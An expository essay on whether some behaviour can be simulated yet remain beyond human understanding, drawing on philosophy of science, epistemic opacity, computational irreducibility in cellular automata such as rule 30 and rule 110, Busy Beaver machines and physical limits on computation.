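# Whether the physical world supports behaviour too complex for humans to understand, even when it can be simulated

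## What does it mean to simulate something without understanding it?

Some systems may behave in ways too complex for any human to understand, even though a computer can reproduce the behaviour accurately. The idea comes up in the philosophy of science, physics, biology and artificial intelligence. Whether such behaviour exists depends partly on what the physical world is like and partly on what we mean by "simulate", "predict", "explain" and "understand", because people use these words as if doing one meant doing the others.

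To simulate a system is to compute its behaviour by applying its rules step by step, accurately enough for the question someone is asking. A person can learn surprisingly little from the result. The physicist Steven Weinberg imagined knowing everything about water molecules and having a computer that could follow each one in a glass of water. He wrote that we would end up with only "a mountain of computer tape", and asked how anyone would find in it the properties of water that interest us, such as turbulence or temperature. Humphreys (2009) quotes the passage in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, while arguing that computers are pushing humans away from the centre of science.

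Being able to predict something is different from understanding why it happens. Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer, recorded the positions of the planets for two decades but could not say where they would go next. Johannes Kepler distilled those records into three laws that let him work out where Venus would be on later days, but he could not correctly explain why the planets followed them. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained why, and they also applied to moons and comets. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses this history to distinguish depths of understanding. It also distinguishes understanding, the state of mind of having a mental model, from explaining, which is mainly an attempt to pass that model on to someone else. A chess grandmaster, for example, may have the model but be unable to put it into words.

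As a working definition, a person understands a system when they have an account of it that is short enough for them to use and that lets them predict, explain and alter its behaviour in the respects that matter. The definition needs to mention people because the question is about what people could ever understand.

### Accounts of understanding

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld 2019) gives the clearest defence of the demand for shortness. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised an entire proof about a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only roughly the structure of the proof and the rules of the system, and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld takes understanding to be this ability. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another,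 in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller store of accurate information. Someone who only knows which button starts a program that prints predictions does not understand much, because the program generates the information.

One might object that science often moves towards complexity. Heat looked simple until physicists traced it to the motion of enormous numbers of molecules. Wilkenfeld replies that people who understand heat know the general principles by which moving molecules produce it, not the details of every molecule. He adds that if the smallest mental state sufficient for understanding a complicated thing fits in a person's mind, it is simpler than the thing. If it doesn't fit, it cannot be what we mean when we say that the person understands. This argument works only for cases where somebody does understand. It doesn't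 show that a small enough state exists for every system, which is the point in dispute.

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, tests understanding by whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without doing the exact calculation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this test from his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. Paul Dirac had a similar standard for equations. According to Today in Science History, he said he understood an equation when he could predict the properties of its solutions without solving it. By this standard, a simulation is close to the opposite of understanding, because it gives the exact answer without providing a qualitative feel for it.

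De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, makes intelligibility rather than truth the crucial condition for understanding. Idealised and even fictional models can therefore yield understanding, so a person can grasp a system without knowing the whole truth about it. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that a theory's intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. Physicists' failure to understand a system today is therefore only weak evidence that humans will never understand it.

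A third approach ties understanding to the ability to answer "what if" questions. In Queloz and Beckmann's example, a novice driver knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid circulates through the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so she can say what would happen if someone replaced only the thermostat. Queloz and Beckmann treat such answers as a sign of understanding. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén builds his account on the same ability, holding that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a model of what depends on what. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) discusses his account alongside Wilkenfeld's and de Regt's, and points out that a model with very many dimensions may fail all three at once by compressing badly,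 allowing no qualitative reading and getting the true causes wrong.

Researchers can use a simulation to answer "what if" questions by changing the input and running it again. But each question needs a new run, and the runs don't show which questions are worth asking.

Several computer scientists have gone further than Wilkenfeld and declared that comprehension simply is compression, a slogan that comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Queloz and Beckmann accept a tight link and reject the identity. The link runs through prediction. An hourly record of rain takes 24 symbols a day, but someone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain can write down the starting hour and any departures from the rule. In general, if D is a body of data, M a model and L the length of a description in bits, the model compresses the data when

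L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

The first term is the space needed to store the model, and the second is the space needed to store whatever the model fails to predict. Better prediction shrinks the second term, so someone who understands a domain can describe it briefly.

Compression does not imply understanding, which is why they deny that the two are identical. A clever stenographer could have made Brahe's catalogue far shorter by rewriting it in shorthand. But nobody could use the shorthand to find Venus, because it would exploit regularities in the notation, whereas Kepler's laws exploited regularities in the motion of the planets. They compare compression to a shadow that understanding casts but that other things can cast too. So they define understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of the domain and that makes prediction and compression possible.

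Extreme brevity can even make an account harder to use. In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod showed that a single line of symbols, using one logical operation where textbooks use five, is enough to derive all of propositional logic. Hardly anybody could reason with it, because even "A or B" takes three uses of the operation, and longer statements grow quickly. People need an account that is both short enough to remember and quick to use. A short account can be very slow to use, most of all in computationally irreducible systems, where the rule is brief and known but the outcome cannot be found with much less work than running it.

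Queloz and Beckmann also have a theory of why people want understanding in such compact form. They argue that people need to know whom to trust and learn from, and that a crisp explanation is a quick test of both. Human understanding therefore has to be compact enough to convey in conversation as well as to remember. A system under pressure only to predict doesn't need to be compact, and they expect it to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which is high predictive power in a model too intricate to communicate. They put many deep learning systems and large climate models in this category. Their hypothesis concerns the pressures that shape understanding, and it leaves open whether a compact account of the same domain exists.

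### Epistemic opacity

The condition of the person with the computer tape is usually called epistemic opacity, which Humphreys defines in two ways. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements. Study can remove the first kind of opacity, but the essential kind holds for any being with the same limits.

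Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a process can be opaque to a person: the machine may generate and discard the steps too fast for the person to access them, or the person may have every step available and still be unable to check them all. What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who knows how an adding circuit works can treat it as a single step, and a program that prints a two-word greeting is not opaque to someone who knows the hardware well enough. They also examine the word "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity. A human following a trillion steps involves no logical contradiction, so the word has to mean impossible in finite time and with finite mental powers. In that sense, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. A person who checked one step a second for eighty years,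 without sleep, would get through about 2.5 billion steps, and a single core of an ordinary processor goes through that many cycles in about a second.

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss claimed that simulations raise few, if any, new philosophical problems, starting a debate that Durán (2019) recounts in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose workings they could not, and that much of what happens in our own brains is like that. These precedents seem real. More importantly for this report, they suggest that natural processes, and not only machines, can be opaque.

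Humphreys defines essential opacity as a property of a process, so it doesn't prove that the resulting behaviour is beyond human understanding. The same behaviour can come from an opaque process and still have a short explanation. Humphreys concedes that if mathematicians found a direct formula for a model that people now have to simulate, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The simulation's billions of steps would be as hard to follow as before, but nobody would need to follow them.

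The philosopher Eric Winsberg, quoted by Doboszewski and Elder (2026) in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describes a deeper kind of opacity in climate models, whose builders do not always know which features account for the models' successes and failures. Even with a complete list of a model's steps, they might not know why it succeeds or fails. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, adds that some opacity in computational methods does not come from the user's limitations at all. If he is right, a cleverer or better trained user may not understand these methods any better.

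### Trust without understanding

A simulation can still be trustworthy when nobody understands it. Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher may justifiably believe the output of a process that nobody can follow in full, provided the process reliably gives trustworthy results. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which requires following every step. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations properly and check its output against the world. They can also test whether the result survives changes to the model, look at how similar methods have succeeded or failed before, and draw on expert knowledge.

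Doboszewski and Elder test the idea on a hard case, the Event Horizon Telescope, which links radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. The data are so sparse that many very different images fit them, and researchers are considering machine learning to work through a growing backlog. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can trust an opaque algorithm where other methods independently check its results, and that there is then little need to make it interpretable. But they find that opacity does harm in one area, the study of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers rely there on simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity, which are opaque in Winsberg's sense, and an algorithm that learned from them would have the same problem.

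A simulation's reliability is a reason to believe its output, but it doesn't explain why the simulation produced that output or show how to change it. Reliability is also a weaker reason for belief in new conditions, where the simulation hasn't been tested and people most want understanding.

### The weak, middle and strong claims

Calling behaviour "too complex to understand" can mean at least three things. The weak claim is that some behaviour has more steps than any person could follow. The calculation about eighty years of checking already establishes this, at least for computers, and Humphreys' essential opacity is a careful version of the same claim.

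The middle claim is that some behaviour that matters to people has no account short enough for a person to hold in mind and use. The claim covers every possible account, including those nobody has thought of yet, so counting steps cannot settle it.

The strong claim is that humans could never understand some behaviour, whatever time, teaching and tools they had. The middle claim could be true and the strong one false if a team with good instruments could together understand an account too long for any one person. The astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist David Deutsch disagree about whether human minds have a limit of this kind.

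### A gas and a lookup table

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording where each one is and how it is moving takes six numbers per molecule, which adds up to far more than any computer could store. Each molecule also collides with others billions of times a second, so no person will ever follow them all.

Yet the pressure obeys a law that fits on a fingernail, and the reason for it fits in a paragraph. Put N molecules of mass m in a cubical box with sides of length ℓ. A molecule heading for one wall at speed v bounces off, gives the wall a push of 2mv, and comes back after a time 2ℓ/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/ℓ. Add up all the molecules and divide by the wall's area, ℓ², and the pressure p comes to N times the average of mv², divided by the volume V. That average is proportional to the temperature T, and in fact equals kT, where k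 is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant. So

pV = NkT.

Anyone who has followed this derivation can answer "what if" questions on the spot. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, because twice as many molecules strike each patch of wall every second. The derivation leaves out the forces between molecules, and the law becomes inaccurate at high densities, but physicists know roughly where and why. The gas's pressure is therefore a counterexample to the middle claim. The gas still illustrates the weak claim, because nobody can say where a particular molecule will be in a minute, though hardly anybody needs to know.

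A table that returns a single zero or one for every string of 30 zeros and ones has 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, and fits on any phone. Running it takes one step, which is to look up the entry. If somebody filled in each entry by tossing a coin, the process would be easy to follow, but there would almost certainly be no short description of what the table does. Mathematicians measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If the table is n bits long, there are 2ⁿ possible tables and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs more than 20 bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in a million can be shortened by more than 20 of its billion or so bits.

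A table of a billion entries set by coin flips does not establish the middle claim, though it might seem to satisfy its wording once somebody uses the table for something. If a bank used it to decide on loans, the table's behaviour would matter a great deal, and no account small enough for a person to hold in mind would reproduce it. But the complete explanation for a refused customer would be that a coin fell that way. Someone who memorised all the entries would know more facts without understanding anything more. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the table has no structure for a mental model to capture, so there is nothing for people to miss. The middle claim is worth arguing about only if it concerns behaviour that has structure.

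A case that did establish it would have to lie between the gas and the table. Imagine a program that sets the dose of a dangerous drug from a patient's measurements and works well even for patients unlike any in its records, which no random table could do. Doctors need to know when it will go wrong and how to correct it. Suppose that every summary short enough to learn gets one patient in ten badly wrong, that those patients share nothing a doctor could be taught to spot, and that the summary improves only as it grows towards the length of the program. That would be strong evidence, but a sceptic could still say that nobody had yet found the right concepts, since Brahe's catalogue also looked like a thick book of numbers until Kepler found the pattern in it. The same reply applies to the models of Sagittarius A*, whose opacity Doboszewski and Elder take as a sign of the limits of current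 understanding. To answer the sceptic, someone would need a reason to think that no short account exists, and years of failing to find one would not be enough.

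## Can simple rules produce behaviour that no shortcut predicts?

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued since the early 1980s that many systems have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they do is to run them. His favourite example is a cellular automaton, which anyone can run with a pencil and squared paper. It is a grid of cells that all change together at each step by one fixed rule. In the elementary kind, the grid is a single row, every cell is 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules.

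### Rule 30 by hand

Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour. If p, q and r are the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the new value is

p XOR (q OR r),

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the two things it joins is 1. The number 30 comes from listing the results for the patterns 111, 110, 101 and so on down to 000. The list is 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

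Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s, and four steps give this:

```
step 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3    0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The centre of step 3 depends on the middle three cells of step 2, which are 1, 0, 0. The cell and its right neighbour are both 0, so the cell copies the 1 on its left. For the centre of step 4, the middle three cells of step 3 are 0, 1, 1, so the cell takes the opposite of the 0 on its left.

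The centre column, read downwards, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the first billion values contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros and never settle into a repeating cycle. He offered $30,000 in prizes for determining whether the column ever starts repeating, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth value always takes at least about n steps of work. Running the rule directly to find that value takes about n² cell updates.

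Rule 150 shows what a shortcut would look like. In arithmetic where only odd and even matter, its formula is p + q + r, and rule 30's is p + q + r + qr. Without the qr term, the pattern is regular and nested. If the rows are numbered from 1, the cell next to the centre is 1 when the row's number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and 0 when it ends in an even number or none. A million ends in six zeros in binary, so that cell is 0 in the millionth row, and we can work this out without drawing the earlier rows.

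### Wolfram's theses

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. Chaos is a different obstacle, in which small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow until they ruin a forecast. With rule 30 we know the starting row and the rule exactly, and the difficulty is the amount of computation.

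In *Four Classes of Behavior*, Wolfram sorts cellular automata into four classes. He first proposed them in 1983, and reached the idea by looking at thousands of pictures. In class 1, almost every starting row leads to the same uniform row. Class 2 rules settle into simple structures that stay put or repeat. Class 3 patterns, including those of rule 30, look random in many respects. Class 4 mixes order and randomness: small structures travel along the row and interact in complicated ways when they meet. According to Wolfram Science, the website of his book, there is usually no easy way to tell a rule's class except to run it, although the form of some rules shows that they can only behave simply.

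Wolfram's boldest thesis is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. Wolfram Science separates two parts of it, the claim that computational sophistication has an upper limit and the much stronger claim that almost everything not obviously simple reaches that limit. Wolfram infers irreducibility from this, because a predictor could jump ahead of such a system only if it were a more powerful kind of computer, and the principle implies that no such computer exists.

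The Principle is hard to test. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical web page, points out that Wolfram states it only in words, and that the phrase "not obviously simple" leaves a defender plenty of room to interpret it. A pattern can also look complex and still have a shortcut. Wolfram's example is the powers of 3 written in base 6, one under another. They form a complicated-looking pattern in which each row follows from the one above by a cellular automaton rule. Yet repeated squaring gives 3 to the power 1,024 in ten multiplications instead of about a thousand. Wolfram Science acknowledges that some systems look complex but are reducible, and says that Wolfram suspects they are very rare.

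If the Principle is true, it also counts against the version of the strong claim that says some natural processes perform computations people could not carry out even in principle. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can already carry out any computation, and under the Principle no natural process can do more than that. But carrying out the computation only simulates the process, so this doesn't show that people could understand it.

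In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that science is still possible despite irreducibility, because an irreducible system always contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that people can work out with limited effort. He thinks science mostly works within these pockets. He also looked for pockets with a neural network. He showed it 32 million examples of how one automaton evolves, then gave it the top half of new patterns and had it fill in the bottom half. It got the simple parts right and the complicated parts only vaguely right. This illustrates the idea, but one network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Some automata do have simpler descriptions at a coarser scale.

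### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest result about an elementary automaton is Matthew Cook's proof that rule 110, which belongs to class 4, is universal. This means that it can carry out any computation if the starting row is set up suitably. Under rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*).

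*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof into two parts. Cook showed that rule 110 can imitate very simple machines called cyclic tag systems. Such a machine holds a string of 0s and 1s and a list of shorter strings that it cycles through. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its string, and if that symbol was a 1, it adds the current item from the list to the end. In rule 110, the travelling structures represent these symbols. Cook also showed that one of these machines can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

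Universality apparently doesn't even require a rule that produces complex behaviour by itself. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigned three rules to the cells of a row in a repeating order. Each rule alone produces only frozen or blinking patterns. With the right coding, three steps of the mixture match one step of rule 110 exactly. On larger grids, more than nine in ten random starts developed this behaviour on their own.

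Some questions about the future of a universal system can't be answered by any general method. This follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. If such a program existed, we could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, finds out whether that program would stop when fed its own text, and does the opposite. When fed its own text, the contrary program would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so no such program can exist. Mathematicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers them all correctly. Physicists have found such classes in models of matter. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example for rule 110, the question of whether a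 particular kind of travelling structure will ever appear from a given middle segment of the starting row.

Undecidability applies to whole classes of questions about an unlimited future. Anyone can still find the colour of a given cell at step 1,000 by running the rule that far. Universality also doesn't prove that prediction from an ordinary starting row is slow. Wolfram notes that universality concerns whether suitable starting rows exist, not what happens from a particular one.

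In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting rule 110 for a given number of steps is P-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem in reasonable time, and that every other problem a computer can solve in reasonable time can be converted into it. A way to predict rule 110 dramatically faster by using many processors at once would therefore speed up all those other problems too, which most computer scientists think is impossible. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that finding the state of a cell in rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. That goes beyond the proof, because nobody has proved that the dramatic speed-up is impossible, and a P-complete system may still have a worthwhile shortcut. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata that imitate a Turing machine deliberately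 slowly, taking for example n² steps to reproduce n steps of the machine. Predicting these automata is P-complete, but anybody who knows about the delay can run the machine directly and get the answer in far fewer steps.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, gives a general guarantee that some computations take long. It shows that there are yes-or-no problems that some program solves in about n³ steps, for an input n symbols long, and that no program can always solve in n² steps. The proof uses a trick like Turing's, in which a program reads the text of another program, runs it on that same text for n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. If a faster program solved the same problem, its answer on its own text would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. The theorem therefore rules out some shortcuts, but it covers problems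 that people construct for the purpose, and rule 30 started from a single cell isn't one of them.

The alternative is to check every program of a given size. In 2026, Wolfram did this in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* for the 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols. He found eight functions that no machine of that size can compute in less than about 2n² steps, where n is the number of digits in the input. This proves that the functions are irreducible for machines of that size, but a larger program might be faster. He also found that a very long computation can have a trivial result. One machine takes up to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps to return its input unchanged, while another does the same in a single step.

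### The state of rule 30

Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible. Mathematicians don't even know whether its centre column eventually repeats, and they have made only slow, partial progress on that question.

In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns of rule 30 can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, because the left cell p equals the centre cell's new value XOR (q OR r), where q is the centre cell and r the right. Two repeating columns would therefore make every column to their left repeat, which is impossible when the pattern starts from a single cell. The argument needs two columns, so it does not rule out a single periodic column.

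Forty years later, in the preprint *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) gave a proof that no column ever becomes permanently constant, whatever finite arrangement of 1s is in the starting row. He notes that an earlier theorem of Jen's had already ruled out a column stuck at 1. No one has yet ruled out the next case, in which the centre column eventually starts alternating 0, 1, 0, 1 and continues for ever.

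Another result limits what a shortcut for rule 30 could look like. The formula for rule 150 needs only a tiny machine that reads the binary digits of the row number from the right and keeps track of whether it has seen an odd or an even number of zeros. By comparing parts of the first 131,072 values of rule 30's centre column, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind would need at least 8,191 internal states to produce that column. This rules out a neat formula of the same type, though there could be one of another type.

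### Attempts to define irreducibility

It is difficult to prove that a system is irreducible when people disagree about what the word means. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) explains why "you must go through every earlier step" is inadequate as a definition. A program might go through slightly different steps, which would technically make the system reducible without providing a meaningful shortcut. For example, a program can compute every second row of rule 30 and skip the rest if it calculates each cell from five earlier cells instead of three.

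In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) offer the most careful repair of the definition of irreducibility. Roughly, a function is irreducible if every way of computing its nth value follows approximately the same path as computing all the earlier values, and they define "approximately" precisely. They then prove that no computation of the nth state can be faster than the simulation. The definition seems sound but is hard to apply, because showing that rule 30 meets it would require a proof about every possible program, which is what people lacked in the first place. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents the problem.

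Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call the usual definition of irreducibility somewhat loose and, "for lack of a better choice", treat irreducible and undecidable as the same. This suits questions about a system's unlimited future, but it misses Wolfram's original concern. Every cell of rule 30 can be computed, and the only issue is how much computation that takes.

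A recent attempt fails outright. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, calls a process P irreducible if, for almost every input i,

K(P(i)|i) ≥ T(i) − c,

where T(i) is the number of steps P takes, c is a constant, and K(P(i)|i) is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. But P is itself such a program, and its length is fixed. The left side can therefore never grow beyond that length plus a constant, however long the process runs, and so no process with ever longer running times satisfies the definition. The formula confuses how long a description is with how long it takes to use.

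### Short descriptions and slow ones

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, measures only the first of these. Most objects have close to the maximum possible value. The counting argument about the coin-flip lookup table applies to strings of any length, and it shows that fewer than one in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits.

The typical string, like that table, has no structure to understand, so this does not prove that the world is full of things without short accounts. The first billion values in the centre column of rule 30 look just as random, but a program of a few lines produces them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

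There is also a limit on what we can prove about a particular object's complexity. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) recounts that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and that Gregory Chaitin showed no formal system can prove an object's complexity to be above a certain threshold. If a system could, a short program could search through all its proofs for the first string that provably requires a program of at least a billion bits, and print that string, contradicting the proof.

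This seems to make it impossible ever to prove that no short account exists, which matters to the sceptic who says that somebody may still find the right concepts. But an account also has to be quick to use, and no theorem rules out proving that no account is both short and quick. There are only finitely many short programs, so someone could in principle run each one for a fixed time and see whether any succeeds. The search would take absurdly long, even for accounts a page in length.

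In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which fits this report's subject much better. An object's logical depth is roughly the running time of the near-shortest programs that produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than an instruction to print the string, with the string attached. An object is deep if a short program takes a long time to produce it and no program of nearly the same length produces it quickly. Bennett thought of depth as stored-up work. For example, a table of the moon's positions contains little that isn't already in the laws of motion and a few starting numbers, but it saves the reader the calculation.

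The centre column of rule 30 would be at least modestly deep if it has no shortcut, but the absence of a shortcut still needs a proof. A deep object can have aspects that are easy to grasp, so depth alone doesn't establish the middle claim, though it does rule out the uninteresting extremes of plain order and plain noise.

### Busy Beavers

Even very small machines can behave in ways that are hard to foresee. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó considered Turing machines with two symbols and a given number of internal states, each started on a blank tape. He asked how many steps the longest-running machine takes among those that eventually stop. With one, two, three and four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No algorithm produces the whole sequence. If one did, we could solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. We would run a machine for the number of steps given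 for its number of states, and if it was still going after that, we would know it would never stop.

There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine takes longer to halt, and checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. Removing duplicates left about 180 million machines. The contributors handled most of them in bulk, with programs that look for evidence that a machine will run for ever, but a few needed individual proofs. One of those few settles into a repeating cycle only after more than 10⁵¹ steps, which weakens the evidence that rule 30 never repeats, since that evidence covers only a billion steps.

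The record machine runs for 47 million steps, far more than anyone would want to follow, so it is a fair example of the weak claim. But the mathematician Pascal Michel found that its whole run can be described in a few lines. At certain moments the tape holds a single block of 1s. The length of this block, n, starts at 0, and dividing n by 3 gives a whole number k and a remainder.

| Remainder | What happens to the block | Steps this takes |
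|---|---|---|
| 0 | its length becomes 5k + 6 | 5k² + 19k + 15 |
| 1 | its length becomes 5k + 9 | 5k² + 25k + 27 |
| 2 | the machine halts | 6k + 12 |

The length goes 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366, 12,284. The last number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the machine stops. The fifteen entries in the right-hand column add up to 47,176,870. A patient person with school arithmetic could check this in half an hour.

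The account explains how the machine works but gives no deep reason why it runs for so long. If the remainders were random, a run would last through fourteen rounds about once in three hundred tries. This machine's long run was luck, and it holds the record because people searched through trillions of machines for the one that ran longest.

Deciding whether a six-state machine halts can be a serious mathematical problem. In 2024, contributors to the same collaboration described a six-state machine that they named Antihydra. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and at each step multiplies by 3/2 and rounds down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It also keeps a counter that starts at zero, goes up by 2 for every even number and goes down by 1 for every odd one. The machine halts if the counter drops below zero. Even and odd numbers seem to turn up about equally often,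 so the counter should climb by about half a point per step, and it becomes less and less likely ever to fall below zero. Nearly everybody expects Antihydra to run for ever, but nobody had proved it by 2025.

The difficulty is old. Wolfram mentions that mathematicians have worked without success on the fractional parts of the powers of 3/2 for at least half a century. Antihydra also resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 when one rule is repeated: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. John Conway showed in 1972 that a generalised family of such problems is undecidable. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that this doesn't settle the original problem, which is one fixed member of the family. Conway's result doesn't settle Antihydra either, and there may be a proof that nobody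 has found yet.

In 2025 a contributor found a six-state machine that halts after more steps than an exponential tower of 2s whose height is another such tower, of 65,536 2s. No computer will ever simulate it to the end, so people know that it halts only because they understand what it does. This is the reverse of the case this report began with, in which people can simulate behaviour but can't understand it.

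### Prediction and understanding

Even if somebody proved that rule 30 has no shortcut, it would seem strange to me, and to most physicists, to say that nobody understands a rule that fits in one sentence.

It is easy to explain why the pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, and why removing the multiplication makes it regular.

People also know what rule 30 does on average. If it starts from a row of random 0s and 1s, every later row is just as random. This is because each block of m new cells could have come from exactly four blocks of m + 2 old cells. The two rightmost old cells can take any values, and the sideways rule then fixes the others, one at a time from right to left. Since every new block has the same number of possible predecessors, all blocks are equally likely. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states a version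 of this result for single cells, and warns that it doesn't apply to the column that grows from a single 1.

People can control rule 30's centre column even though they cannot predict it. Condrey points out that for any finite sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a starting row that makes the centre column print it. To find that row, one picks the cells to the right of the centre, runs the rule sideways from the desired column, and reads off the cells needed on the left. If understanding means being able to predict, explain and alter behaviour in the respects that matter, as in the working definition, then people understand rule 30 fairly well. They lack a quick way to find individual cells, which is much like not knowing where a particular molecule of a gas will be in a minute.

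The comparison with a gas fails when a single detail decides something important. No average reveals whether a program halts, for example. If a row of rule 110 were running the drug-dosing program from the earlier example, a doctor could know everything that Cook knows about rule 110 and still have no idea when the program will give a dangerous dose, because the same facts would be true of a row running a chess program. The doctor would need an account of the dosing program itself, and whether a short one exists depends on that program and not on the rule that runs it.

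## Do real physical systems carry out such computations?

A laptop is a physical object that can run rule 110, so the physical world allows any behaviour that a program can produce within the available space, time and energy. If a drug-dosing program can work well and have no short account, then somebody can build a box that doses patients in that way. The middle claim would be true of that box, whatever we discovered about rivers or crystals. But engineers shield a laptop's chips from disturbance and supply them with power, and it is much less clear whether anything similar happens in nature.

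### How much computing fits in a kilogram

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the most that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could ever compute. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the old one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the system can perform at most

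2E/πħ

operations a second. If all the energy in the kilogram goes into computing, E is mc², and the limit comes to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Memory depends on how many different states the matter can be in, which its entropy measures. Lloyd estimates a maximum of about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Nobody is likely to build this computer, because its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. A less extreme computer, a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, would store about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

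Lloyd used the same reasoning in *Computational capacity of the universe* to conclude that the universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits if we leave out gravity. One way to rule out every short and quick account of a behaviour would be to try all the short programs, but there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, programs that are just 400 bits (about fifty typed characters) long. The universe could not have tried them all, even at one operation each. Proving that an interesting behaviour has no usable account a page long would therefore take a mathematical argument that avoids the search.

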